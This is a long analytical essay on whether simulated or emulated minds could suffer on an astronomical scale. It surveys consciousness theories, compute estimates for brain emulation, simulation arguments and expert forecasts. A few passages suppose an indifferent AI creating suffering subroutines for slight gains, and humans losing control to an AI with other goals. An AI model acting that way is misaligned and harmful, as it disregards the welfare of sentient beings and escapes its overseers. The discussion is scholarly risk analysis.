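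David Chalmers defends the third step by considering the alternatives. If the person's experience faded as the operation went on, then at the halfway point a tomato that used to look bright red would look dull pink, but the person would sincerely insist that it was bright red. They would be attentive and reason as well as ever, yet be completely wrong about their own experience. If their experience instead vanished all at once, a single neuron would make the difference between a vivid inner life and none. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe.

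Some opponents reject the first step. Schwitzgebel describes the philosopher Rosa Cao's objection that neurons do far more than send and receive electrical signals. They have tens of thousands of ion channels in their membranes, they respond to gases and to chemicals in the blood, and some changes inside them build up for a long time before affecting any signal. A device that reproduced all this might have to be another biological neuron.

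This makes a perfect replacement doubtful, but functionalists can use Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard, which allows errors smaller than the brain's own noise. People stay conscious despite that noise, so it would be surprising if these errors removed all experience. The person's behaviour might change a little, however, which would make the argument less tidy.

Schwitzgebel himself rejects the third step. Since the artificial neurons send the same signals as the old ones, the person will say "I feel fine" whether or not they still feel anything, so their report is no evidence that they do. Chalmers can reply that this makes the person's sincere belief oddly disconnected from their experience, but that oddness doesn't show it is impossible. The same problem affects Karnofsky's second argument, that a digital copy of him would insist it was conscious and no reasoning could persuade it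 otherwise.

A supporter of IIT can accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth. A network of a billion separate devices, each acting physically on its neighbours, might have the causal structure that the theory requires for consciousness, but a program that calculates on an ordinary processor what those devices would do does not. Karnofsky moves from the network to the program in a single sentence, and IIT implies that consciousness is lost in that move.

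### When does the djinn's victim suffer?

The physicist Anthony Aguirre tests functionalism from the opposite direction in a short story, *A Simulacrum of Revenge*. A djinn wants to make a man suffer over and over, and believes that a computational copy is as good as the original. It doesn't know what the man's brain computes, but reasons that a sufficiently exact simulation of the matter in the brain must include whatever that is. It then improves its method in several steps:

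1. It tries a simulation based on classical physics, then worries that this might miss something and switches to quantum physics. It calculates the state of the man and his surroundings one moment at a time.
2. A quantum state develops into many branches, each with a different course of events. The djinn at first keeps one branch and deletes the rest, but has no good rule for when to do this. It decides to keep them all, which also gives it more suffering.
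3. It finds a shortcut. It rewrites the starting state as a sum of states that each have a definite energy, because these change in a very simple way. It can now calculate the man's state at any time without calculating the moments in between.

The formula for the shortcut is

ψ(t) = c₁e^(−iE₁t/ħ) φ₁ + c₂e^(−iE₂t/ħ) φ₂ + …

Here *ψ(t)* is the complete state at time *t*, each *φ* is a state with energy *E*, and each *c* is a fixed number that measures how much of that state the sum contains. As time passes, each term only rotates, like the hand of a clock.

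The shortcut makes the djinn uneasy. If it calculates only a tenth of the moments, does the man suffer a tenth as much? Is a single moment enough if, in that moment, he remembers suffering? The formula already determines every moment, so perhaps the suffering begins when the djinn finishes rewriting the state. But rewriting the state only changes its mathematical description, like measuring a room in feet instead of metres. Then choosing the starting state and the laws should be enough to create the suffering, without any calculation. The djinn then accidentally imagines a state in which the man is extremely happy, and wonders whether it has just created a great deal of joy. It is left with a page of mathematics that nobody has computed and that doesn't seem to be suffering.

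The story shows that a functionalist can't treat mathematically equivalent methods as interchangeable. If the methods were interchangeable, either merely describing a person in agony would cause agony, or the first simulation would not have caused any. Someone who says that running the right computation is enough for feeling therefore has to explain what counts as running it.

Kanai and Ma's test offers an answer. In the moment-by-moment simulation, each state of the computer causes the next, as in a brain. If the djinn interfered with a simulated nerve at noon, the later states would change. With the shortcut, the djinn calculates the man's states at noon and one o'clock separately from the same list of numbers, so altering the noon result has no effect on the one o'clock result. The shortcut gives the same results as the simulation, but the man's thoughts no longer cause each other. A functionalist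 can therefore say that the suffering stopped when the djinn adopted the shortcut, and that the uncomputed formula never contained any.

A drawback of this answer is that two machines could produce identical records of a man's screams, and the functionalist would have to say that he suffered in only one. The answer is also unclear about mixed cases, such as a program that calculates most moments in order but looks up a few stored results. The story is therefore a reason to doubt that functionalism has a precise account of when experience occurs, but not a reason to think that an ordinary brain emulation would feel nothing. An emulation would have to work step by step anyway, because no such shortcut is known for a network of neurons that fire when they reach a threshold.

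### Pain that doesn't bother anyone

An emulation might be conscious but unable to suffer. It might see colours and hear music without being bothered by anything that happened to it. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) notes that theorists disagree about whether a being could be conscious without having any good or bad feelings. The main theories of consciousness don't settle this, because they are meant to explain which systems have experiences, not which experiences are bad.

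Pain has parts that can vary independently. One is the sense of where the pain is, how strong it is and whether it burns or stabs. Another is how much it bothers you. The somatosensory cortex is more involved in the first, and the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula in the second, though their roles overlap.

People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow damage to the insula, recognise pain but aren't distressed by it. They may smile when a doctor pricks them and not try to pull away. Some patients who take morphine, or who have had surgery on the cingulate cortex for severe chronic pain, say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. So when the simulated woman touches the hot stove, her brain model might register a burn, and she might even feel it, without suffering.

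An operator could not rule out suffering just by controlling the signals that reach an emulation, because suffering does not require bodily pain. If the body simulator never sent a pain signal, the woman would never feel a burn, but she might still be lonely or terrified of what the operator would do next.

If functionalism is true and an emulation copies all the relevant workings of a brain, it will also copy the ones that make pain unpleasant. A designer who wanted workers that couldn't suffer would have to remove those workings without damaging anything else. Pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but aren't bothered by it, suggests that this might be possible for pain. But people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, so the designer would need another way to make the workers avoid damage, at least if they controlled robots. Nobody knows whether every kind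 of distress can be removed from a human mind while leaving the person able to work.

### Would a flawed copy suffer more?

Early emulations will probably be inaccurate, and it isn't obvious whether this would make them suffer more or less than an accurate copy. Kanai and Ma consider an assumption that would make small errors harmless. It says that for some constant *L*,

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organisation.

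If *L* is small, an emulation that is nearly right will feel nearly what the original would have felt. But the effects of a tiny dose of LSD suggest that *L* is large for some kinds of error. The formula also leaves open whether the change would be for better or worse.

Some errors would probably reduce suffering. A very crude model might have no experiences at all. If time steps that were too long made neurons fire together throughout an emulated brain, the result might resemble a generalised seizure, in which a person usually loses consciousness. The emulation might then be unconscious rather than in agony.

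Other errors could make suffering worse. Brains can reduce pain in several ways, including with opioids that the body makes itself. A model that copied only the wiring and the timing of signals would leave these chemicals out, and might feel pain with no natural relief. Minnick and colleagues' virtual fly had a comparable fault, an overactive memory centre, and the same fault in circuits that handle distress could cause terrible suffering.

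Errors in the simulated body might also cause pain. Many people who have lost an arm or a leg feel pain in the missing limb, and a stroke that damages sensory pathways can cause lasting pain in uninjured parts of the body. A brain model that received strange or incomplete signals from its virtual body might have similar pains. Linssen and Koene add that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it, so one that seemed healthy in its first week might deteriorate later.

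Suffering need not rise steadily as emulations become more accurate in the ways that matter for sentience. At some stage they may be accurate enough to feel pain but still lack the normal protections against it. Builders couldn't rely on the emulations to report this, because a fault might affect their speech too. Employers would also have more reason to fix errors that interfered with work than errors that only made the emulated worker miserable.

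### What experts believe

Caviola and Saad's 67 experts gave a median probability of 90% that conscious computers are possible in principle. By contrast, Caviola says in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible.

In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, which Schwitzgebel cites, 25% expected actual AI systems to be conscious within ten years, and 70% expected this by 2100. Most of these researchers don't study consciousness, and their answers don't translate directly into a probability for brain emulations. For functionalists, an accurate emulation is a better candidate for consciousness than a chatbot, because it copies a system that we already know to be conscious.

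There is also indirect evidence from philosophers. In a survey Karnofsky cites, 56.5% accepted physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical, and 27.1% rejected it. He expects the vast majority of physicalists to agree that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a human would be conscious, because he thinks biological views are unpopular, but this is his impression and not a survey result. Physicalists can also support IIT or Seth's view, whose supporters think consciousness depends on physical properties that a simulation lacks.

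None of these surveys asked whether a simulated person could suffer. The high estimates from people who study digital minds make it unreasonable to dismiss the possibility, but those people would have to choose between theories that disagree too much for the percentages to settle the question.

### How much detail each theory requires

On functionalist theories, whether a simulated person feels anything depends on how closely the software copies the brain, but on the other theories even a perfect software copy would not be enough for feeling.

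| Theory | What a simulated person needs in order to have experiences | Detail the software needs | Could an ordinary computer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Information that reaches many parts of the system at once | Perhaps only the main components and how they share information | Yes |
| Higher-order | Representations of its own mental states | Perhaps only the processes that produce them | Yes |
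| Local recurrence | The right kind of feedback in sensory processing | Probably groups of neurons, perhaps single ones | Probably |
| Kanai and Ma's functionalism | The same responses to internal interference as a brain | Unknown, but enough to preserve those responses | Possibly |
| Integrated information | Physical parts that affect each other as a brain's parts do | No amount is enough | No, but brain-like hardware might |
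| Searle's biological view | The biological processes that brains use | No amount is enough | No |
| Seth's biological view | A living system, though not necessarily one based on carbon | No amount is likely to be enough | Unlikely |

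## How many simulated people could be run?

The number of simulated people that a computer could run at normal speed is the computer's speed divided by the computation one brain needs per second. Nobody knows how much computation a brain needs to within a factor of many thousands. The AI chips made in the last two years could together run anywhere from a few people to a few hundred million, if anyone had a working model of a brain.

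### All of human history on one computer

The best-known estimate is in Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether we live in a simulation. He wanted to know how much computation it would take to simulate the whole mental history of humankind. He assumed that 100 billion people had lived for 50 years each, that a year has 30 million seconds, and that a brain needs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, a range he took from earlier estimates. The multiplication goes like this:

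10^11 people × 50 years × 3 × 10^7 seconds = 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of life

1.5 × 10^20 × (10^14 to 10^17) = 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations.

The total printed in the paper, 10^33 to 10^36, is fifteen times too low, but the error doesn't affect Bostrom's argument because the computer he compares it with is so powerful. He cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, and he considers this conservative because it relies only on design principles that engineers already understand. Such a machine would complete the upper printed total in a millionth of a second and the corrected one in fifteen millionths. He also mentions Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would perform 10^21 operations per second, though nobody has built either machine.

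How much detail a brain model needs affects the estimate far more than the slip does. The table repeats the calculation for some of the levels of detail in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. The last column divides the combined speed of recent AI chips, about 2.6 × 10^22 operations per second, by the speed needed to run one brain model.

| Detail of the brain model | Operations per second for one brain | Time for a planet-sized computer to run all human mental history | Brains that recent AI chips could run at normal speed |
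|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's lower figure | 10^14 | 15 billionths of a second | 260 million |
| Bostrom's upper figure | 10^17 | 15 millionths of a second | 260,000 |
| Level 4 (when each neuron fires) | 10^18 | 150 millionths of a second | 26,000 |
| Level 5 (compartments of each neuron) | 10^22 | 1.5 seconds | 2 or 3 |
| Level 6 (chemical concentrations) | 10^25 | 25 minutes | None |
| Level 10 (single molecules) | 10^43 | About 50 trillion years | None |

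A planet-sized computer could rerun human history many times a day if level 6 or anything coarser is enough, but it couldn't run even one brain at normal speed if the model has to follow every molecule.

### What existing computers could run

The figure for recent chips comes from *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a January 2026 report by Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He estimates that the AI chips produced in 2025 could together perform about 1.3 × 10^22 operations per second. His most cautious scenario assumes that production never grows, so chips made in 2026 bring the total to 2.6 × 10^22. The real total is probably higher, because production has been growing fast and his figure leaves out chips made before 2025.

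On the other hand, the estimate of 26,000 brains assumes that every chip works at its peak speed, which never happens, and it ignores memory. A level 4 model of one brain needs about 8,000 terabytes. Two years' production at Shiller's rate is about 10 million chips, and each chip of the kind he counts holds about a fifth of a terabyte. If the models had to fit in the chips' own memory, there would be room for only about 250 brains. Slower storage could hold more, but the simulated people would then run slowly.

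Shiller's scenarios for computing capacity in 2050 range from 10^23 to 3 × 10^27 operations per second. If all of that went to brain emulations, it could run between 100,000 and 3 billion people at level 4, or between 10 and 300,000 at level 5. Electricity could constrain the higher scenarios, but he doesn't expect it to be a major limit until capacity rises above 10^23 to 10^24. He calculates that 1% of the world's present power supply would support about 10^23 operations per second with current chips, and chips are becoming about 40% more efficient each year. He treats all his scenarios as lower bounds because they leave out the possibility that AI speeds up hardware design.

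### Speed, copies and surroundings

For suffering, the total time that simulated people live through matters more than how many of them there are. If a computer performs *C* operations per second for *T* years, and one second of a person's experience takes *c* operations, the total is

life-years = C × T / c.

This formula doesn't include the speed at which the minds run. A mind that runs a thousand times faster uses a thousand times as much computing power, so the operator can run only a thousandth as many at once. But faster minds leave everyone else less time to notice that something is wrong. At a thousandfold speed, someone could live through ten bad years in less than four days.

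Copying a simulated mind avoids the need to scan another brain or simulate another childhood, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to run each copy.

A simulator can reduce the computation needed most by not simulating things that nobody observes. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, say that simulating every atom in the observable universe at normal speed might take more than 10^80 operations per second, compared with 10^15 to 10^20 for a single mind. A simulator would therefore fill in details only when somebody looks. Bostrom's estimate of the computation needed for ancestor simulations depends on this, because it counts only the computation inside people's heads.

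With that saving, the surroundings usually take little computing power compared with the brains. The exception is at his lowest figure for a brain, 10^14 operations per second. A simulated body and convincing surroundings would take several times that, so counting them would reduce the 260 million people in the table to something like 50 million, unless many people shared the same surroundings.

Some surroundings are also hard to fake. Turchin and colleagues give the example of the Bitcoin network, which they estimate performed about 10^23 operations per second in 2019. Simulated people could check such computers' answers, so a simulator would presumably have to do the calculations. That would take as much computing as simulating 100,000 brains at level 4, although the comparison is loose because Bitcoin computers do only one specialised kind of calculation.

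### Solipsist simulations

A simulator could save even more computation by leaving out most of the people. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, uses the term "solipsist simulation", after the idea that only one's own mind exists, for one that computes a single mind in detail and the rest of the world superficially. He calls a simulation "solipsish" if it contains a few people in a small area for a short time. He quotes Robin Hanson's example of someone in the future who wants to attend a party at the turn of the millennium. The simulation includes the guests and perhaps a few people visible from the building. If the visitor leaves to explore the city, the simulator can erase the guests and create people for the streets outside.

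The computing power needed to simulate everyone on Earth once could instead run about 7 billion solipsist simulations, in which only one person is fully simulated. Turchin and colleagues therefore expect this kind of simulation to be the most common. But Tomasik doubts that solipsist simulations would be very convincing. It's hard to imitate someone's friends and family without simulating them, and the friends would be more believable if they had fully simulated friends of their own. Since these relationships connect almost everyone, he thinks simulating the whole population might be easiest. A simulator who only needed one person's experience of a quiet afternoon could presumably simulate much less.

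Solipsist simulations reduce suffering only if the simulator wants a fixed number of runs. A historian who needs a thousand versions of one politician's life could avoid creating billions of victims by simulating everyone else only superficially. But if she intends to use all of a fixed amount of computing power, she will run more simulations, and there will be about as many fully simulated people as before.

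Tomasik raises the same problem about simulated wildlife. If a simulated Earth had fewer animals, each run would take less computing power, and the simulators might respond by running more Earths. He adds that scientists may need only a limited number of runs, in which case they would use the spare computing power for something else, which might involve less suffering.

### Do identical copies add to the suffering?

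The sums so far count every running copy separately. Some people think that if two computers run exactly the same mind through the same experience, there is only one experience. On that view, running an hour of suffering a million times is no worse than running it once, whereas if every copy counts, the runs contain about 114 years of suffering.

Tomasik thinks every copy counts, and he quotes an argument from Bostrom's 2006 paper on duplicated brains. If the universe is infinite, our best physical theories imply that every possible state of a human brain almost certainly exists somewhere already. If a second instance of an experience added nothing, causing pain could never make the world worse, because that exact pain would already exist elsewhere. Bostrom thinks we should reject any view with this consequence.

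This is a strong objection to ignoring duplicates, but an infinite universe is also a problem for people who count them. If there are already infinitely many instances of a pain, one more doesn't increase the total. Both sides probably need a rule that limits the count to what someone's actions affect. A person who ignores duplicates could then say that a second copy in the same data centre adds nothing, and that a copy in a distant galaxy is irrelevant.

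Intuitions conflict about whether repeating an identical simulation adds suffering. If an operator has already run a terrible hour once, it seems wrong to say that she may run it again because this would do no further harm. But engineers sometimes run the same calculation on three processors at once and compare the results to catch errors. If every copy counts, a simulated person on such a system suffers three times as much as on an ordinary one, though the only difference is the error checking.

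Turchin and colleagues discuss a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that makes counting simulated people even harder. He imagines flat creatures whose brains have some thickness, so one can be split into two thinner brains that each work exactly as before. A computer could in theory be split in a similar way, because it stores each piece of data as an electric charge, which can be divided. It would be odd if the number of minds jumped from one to two when nothing about the computation had changed. Turchin and colleagues suggest weighting minds by the energy their computation uses. They are trying to work out how likely we are to be simulated, but the same rule could apply to suffering. A billion simulated people who each used a millionth of the energy of a human brain would then count as a thousand people.

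That rule avoids the sudden jump, but few people would accept its implication that a simulated person's headache would become twice as bad for the world if the operator moved her to a computer that used twice as much electricity.

The dispute affects fewer cases than it might seem to, because a thousand copies of an accountant, for example, stop being identical as soon as they open different files. Tomasik also expects simulations run by different civilisations to differ in many small ways, though he admits that someone who discounts exact copies might discount near copies too. Discounting exact copies matters most when someone reruns one recorded stretch of experience. This is easy with software, because a program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs does exactly the same thing again.

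### A forecast for digital minds

The capacity calculations show how many minds computers could run, but most computers will be used for other things. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* attempts to forecast how many there will be. It covers AI systems, not brain emulations. Shiller counts an AI system as a digital mind if it shows several of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to deal with an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. He sets aside the separate question of whether such a system feels anything.

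He considers four things that someone might want to measure:

- the number of individuals;
- the amount of computation they perform;
- how much their welfare matters;
- their influence on society.

He mainly counts individuals, and he identifies them by the roles they fill. If one program on one group of chips acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, he counts a hundred minds.

His first method starts from demand. For each possible use, such as virtual friends, office workers or robot pets, he guesses when the first suitable product will appear, how many customers might want it, how quickly they will adopt it and what share of the products will qualify as minds. A computer then draws values at random from these guesses many times and records the results. These are the totals for all the uses together:

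| Year | Median | Average | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

The high estimate adds the high figures for every use, so it describes a future in which all the uses succeed at once. The averages are far above the medians because a few of the random futures contain enormous numbers. For example, the median for virtual employees in 2050 is zero, while the average is about 1.3 billion.

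Virtual companions and assistants make up most of the median total. The average depends more on virtual workers and on what Shiller calls simulants, digital minds that live in simulated worlds for research, art or entertainment. Simulants are the closest category in his forecast to the simulated people discussed in this report, but he describes them as highly speculative because they meet no obvious need.

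Shiller's second method starts from supply. He multiplies the world's AI computing power by the share that might go to digital minds, and divides by the computing power that one mind needs. In his moderate scenario for 2050, with a share of 0.01% and 10^15 operations per second for each mind, the result is

3.25 × 10^25 × 0.0001 / 10^15 ≈ 3 million minds.

If the share is 0.1% and a mind needs only as much computing as a small language model, the result is 23 billion. Across all his scenarios, the total for 2050 ranges from about a thousand to more than 200 trillion. If each mind were a level 4 brain emulation, the 3 million would fall to about 3,000.

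He concludes that demand, rather than computing power, will probably limit the number of digital minds. This seems right for chatbots, but it doesn't apply to brain emulations, each of which may need thousands or millions of times as much computation. The forecast also rests on one person's guesses about products that don't exist yet, as he acknowledges.

Counting individuals can mislead anyone interested in suffering, because some minds would be active far more than others. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend runs for 6 hours a week, while a virtual researcher runs continuously at ten times human speed. In a year the friend would have 13 days of activity and the researcher ten years, so one researcher would count for about 280 friends. He also weights minds by how strongly they show the five traits. Each trait scores from 1 to 3, and the weight is

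(sum of the scores)² / 225,

which is 0.87 for the friend and 0.36 for the researcher. With both adjustments, the researcher still counts for more than a hundred friends.

### How many life-years would exceed human history?

Human history comes to about 3 trillion life-years if people have lived for 30 years on average. (Bostrom's figure of 50 years would make it 5 trillion.) Simulated people who suffered as much per year as past people would have to live for 3 trillion years in total to match the suffering in human history. The historical definition of an s-risk requires vastly more suffering than that. If "vastly more" means a thousand times as much, the threshold is 3 × 10^15 life-years.

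Recent AI chips could run 26,000 people at level 4, so they would take more than 100 million years to match human history. In Shiller's most optimistic scenario for 2050, all the world's AI chips together would take about a thousand years to match it and a million years to reach the threshold. If a brain needs only 10^15 operations per second, they would match human history in one year and reach the threshold in a thousand. A planet-sized computer running level 4 models would reach the threshold in a tenth of a second.

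These times would be shorter if the simulated people suffered more than past people did. If people in the past spent a tenth of their lives in serious suffering and the simulated people suffered all the time, every figure would fall by a factor of ten.

Including animals in the comparison raises the threshold enormously, mainly because animals have existed for so long. Today's 8 billion people would live through the human total of three trillion life-years in 375 years, but animals have existed for roughly 500 million years. Even if all the animals alive at any one time had, between them, only as much experience as 8 billion people, the past would contain 4 × 10^18 life-years, more than a million times the human total.

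The true figure could be much higher, depending on how we count small creatures. Tomasik weights each animal's life by the complexity of its experience, so that a fly might count for a hundredth of a human. In one example he supposes that wild animals have 10,000 times as much experience as humans in total. He made the ratio up for the sake of the example, and nobody has a reliable figure, but it shows how far the threshold could move:

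| What the past includes | Life-years in the past | Threshold at a thousand times as much | Time for a planet-sized computer at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^15 | A tenth of a second |
| Animals, if they have as much experience as 8 billion people | 4 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^21 | A day and a half |
| Animals, if they have 10,000 times as much | 4 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^25 | 40 years |

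All these times assume the computer does nothing else. Tomasik guesses that advanced civilisations might devote about a millionth of their computation to detailed simulations of planets at roughly our stage of history, though he thinks the share could be close to 100% or less than 10^−15. Using a millionth of its capacity, the planet-sized computer would pass the human threshold in about a day and the highest animal threshold in 40 million years.

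## How likely are these scenarios?

Nobody can give a reliable probability that simulated minds will suffer on an astronomical scale. Several conditions would all have to hold, and two people who disagree moderately about each one can reach overall probabilities that differ by a factor of hundreds. The closest published estimates are for related questions, such as whether space colonisation would increase suffering or when computers will first have experiences.

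### Five conditions in a row

Simulated minds would cause an s-risk only if someone can build them (*A*) and has a motive to run a great many (*M*), the minds are sentient (*S*), they suffer severely enough (*D*), and nobody prevents it (*N*).

The probability of the whole chain is

P = P(A) × P(M given A) × P(S given A, M) × P(D given A, M, S) × P(N given all the rest).

Each factor applies only if the earlier conditions hold. Someone who doubts that anyone will ever emulate a brain should therefore lower only the first factor, because the second applies only if someone has succeeded.

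Here are two sets of invented values for the first four factors:

| Condition | Worried forecaster | Doubtful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Motive and scale | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Sentience | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Severe suffering | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All four | 0.0075 | 0.00001 |

The worried forecaster arrives at about 1 in 130 and the doubtful one at 1 in 100,000. Their estimates for any single condition differ by at most a factor of ten, but the differences multiply to a factor of 750. The evidence on brain emulation and consciousness is too weak to rule out either column.

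These results leave out the chance that someone prevents the suffering. If both forecasters think that someone would step in half the time, both results halve. But the chance of prevention depends on the other conditions. People are more likely to protect simulated minds if they know that the minds are sentient, and a civilisation that already runs trillions of them may depend too much on their work to stop running them.

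The estimates also depend on whether the definition's historical baseline includes animals. Including them raises the threshold by a factor of a million or more, so a forecaster who does so should give lower values for scale and for severe suffering.

### Do many unlikely routes add up?

The chain describes one route at a time, and there may be many. In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor argue that creating extremely powerful agents with alien values and no compassion could lead to vast suffering in one way or another. Each scenario may be improbable, but any one of them would be enough. They add that people tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of several events will happen. In psychological experiments, people have judged "this or that will happen" to be less likely than one of the two events alone, which is impossible.

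If there are *n* independent routes and each has probability *p*, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Ten routes at 1% each give 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

The routes to suffering among simulated minds aren't independent, however, because all of them need sentient simulations. Together they can't be more probable than the possibility of such simulations. In each row of this table, every one of the ten routes still has an overall probability of 1%:

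| Chance that sentient simulations are possible | Chance of each route if they are | Chance of at least one route |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 5% | 8.0% |
| 2% | 50% | 2.0% |

So the argument is persuasive to someone who is fairly sure that software can feel and doubts only that anyone would misuse it, but hardly persuasive to someone whose main doubt is whether software can feel, because that doubt applies to every route.

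The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* makes the same argument about s-risks in general, and answers this objection by arguing that ruling out one route wouldn't rule out the others. Even if digital minds were impossible, a vastly larger version of factory farming or a permanent tyranny could still cause astronomical suffering. That is true, but it makes the argument stronger for s-risks as a whole than for simulated minds.

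Splitting routes is also an easy way to lengthen a list of them. "Simulations for research" can become separate entries for history, evolution and psychology, but the original probability must then be divided among the three.

Dependence between routes matters less to someone who cares about the expected amount of suffering, because expected amounts add whether or not the routes are independent. A catastrophe is less likely in the bottom row of the table than in the top row, but if one occurs, about five of the ten routes will probably happen together.

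### Which fidelity does each scenario need?

In every scenario, the simulation must be faithful enough to produce sentience, because otherwise nobody suffers. The scenarios differ in whether the operator is looking for sentience and in what else the operator needs.

| Scenario | Does it need fidelity for prediction? | Is sentience part of the aim? | Does it need fidelity for identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
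| An AI predicts particular people | Yes | No | No |
| Research on history or evolution | Yes, at least for groups | No, unless experience is the subject | No |
| Copied workers | Only for the job | No | No |
| Suffering subroutines | No | No | No |
| Sadism | No | Yes | No |
| Threats to create suffering strangers | No | Yes, if the threat is sincere | No |
| Revenge on a particular person | Perhaps, to make the likeness convincing | Yes | Yes, if the avenger cares who suffers |
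| Reviving the dead | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a likeness isn't enough |

In the first four rows, sentience is an accident. An AI that found a good shortcut for predicting people might never create a mind, and no one would count that as a failure. But a sadist would have failed if his simulation couldn't suffer, so he would have a reason to look for hardware and software that could. That makes sentience more likely in his case, although he would be no better than anyone else at checking for it.

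Scenarios in which the simulated mind must be a particular person also require someone to have preserved enough information about that person. The chance that any given reader will be simulated is therefore much lower than the chance that anyone will be.

### Good intentions and indifference

The optimists' case begins with what powerful agents are likely to want. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue that future agents will probably value things that we value or regard as neutral, and are very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad. If such agents can shape the world as they like, most of the futures they aim for should therefore be good or harmless by our standards.

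Technology could also make it unnecessary to cause suffering in pursuit of other goals. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it may be more feasible to create digital minds that achieve important goals without suffering than to arrange this for humans or animals. DiGiovanni mentions encouraging trends, such as improvements in human health and life satisfaction and growing moral concern for more kinds of beings, as well as the prospect that cultivated meat will end the demand for farmed animals. He also lists the lack of direct evidence for s-risks among the general reasons to think them very improbable, and says the worst ones seem much less likely than human extinction.

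Pessimists reply that these scenarios could happen even if hardly anyone wants suffering. Althaus and Gloor point out that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. We can learn about agents' ends from what they value, but in most of the scenarios suffering is a means or a by-product. Brauner and Grosse-Holz partly agree, since they think most of the future's expected disvalue plausibly comes from outcomes that indifferent or malicious agents control.

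Much of the disagreement can therefore be put in terms of cost. Let *c* be the extra cost of a design that avoids suffering, and *v* the most that the builder would pay to avoid it. The builder chooses the kinder design if

c < v.

For a completely indifferent AI, *v* is zero, so it would accept no extra cost. For humans who care a little, *v* is small but positive, and better technology may bring *c* below it. Optimists expect *c* to fall close to zero, but that may not be enough if *v* is also close to zero, as pessimists expect.

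Factory farming is the pessimists' main precedent because it shows a low *v* in people who aren't cruel. Most consumers would prefer that animals didn't suffer, but they buy the cheaper meat. Althaus and Gloor conclude that technology has so far been bad overall for animals in human hands. They add that evolution, which has no aims, produced enormous suffering among wild animals.

Factory farming is an imperfect precedent. Farmers can't easily breed a chicken that is indifferent to a cage, whereas a programmer may be able to remove distress from a piece of software. Digital minds might also be able to argue for themselves in plain language, though a company could train its systems not to complain. A chicken's distress is also visible to anyone who enters the shed. The strength of the comparison depends on whether builders will be able to recognise suffering in software, which they can't do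 now.

An indifferent AI could accidentally create happy subroutines as well as suffering ones, as Althaus and Gloor acknowledge. They suspect that suffering is more likely, because there may be fewer ways to arrange matter into something we would value highly than into something we would strongly disvalue. This is only a hunch, since nobody has a way to count such arrangements. In any case, happy minds would not reduce the number of suffering ones.

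The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, perhaps much more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they think acquaintances who put the ratio at a million to one are overconfident, given how little anyone knows. They suspect wishful thinking, since it is more cheerful to think about working towards a utopia than about preventing torment.

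Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether preventing human extinction is good on balance. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues wrote a critical response explaining why it might not be. But even if it is, an s-risk could still be likely, because a future can be good overall and contain astronomical suffering.

### What Tomasik's 70% covers

Tomasik gives a probability of about 70% that if humans or their successors colonise space, this will cause more suffering than it prevents. This is not the probability of an s-risk from simulated minds, because it is conditional on colonisation and covers suffering from every source, including wildlife on other planets and things nobody has thought of yet. It also counts any net increase in suffering, however small, and does not weigh happiness against it. The estimate leaves out any compromise that people worried about suffering might reach with people who want to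 settle space.

Tomasik's main reason is that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's light, and a civilisation that captured much more could run many times as many minds as the planet's biology supports. Total suffering would therefore probably rise unless suffering was extremely rare among those minds. Colonisers might relieve the suffering of alien animals, but no one has found such animals, and Tomasik doubts that many people would support missions to help them.

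He remains uncertain largely because of aliens, who might colonise our part of the universe if we don't. In one of his examples, colonisation causes 1 unit of suffering if aliens do it, and 0.5 units if humans do it and keep control. There is a 50% chance that humans lose control, for instance to an AI with other goals, and then the result is as bad as with aliens. The expected suffering from human colonisation is

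0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

If humans stay at home and aliens arrive with probability *p*, the expected suffering is *p*. Human colonisation is therefore better only if *p* is above 0.75, and Tomasik thinks it is hard to be that confident that aliens would come. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The 70% is his actual estimate, but it is one person's judgement, not the output of a model.

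### What experts forecast in 2025

Caviola and Saad carried out their survey in February and March 2025. Of the 67 participants, 18 did research on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 7 were professional forecasters and 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. A digital mind, for the survey, was any computer system capable of subjective experience whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human. These were the median answers:

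| Question | Median |
|---|---|
| Will anyone ever create a digital mind? | 73% |
| By 2030? | 20% |
| By 2040? | 40% |
| By 2050? | 50% |
| By 2100? | 65% |
| Will the first one be a machine-learning system? | 50% |
| Will the first one be a brain simulation? | 15% |

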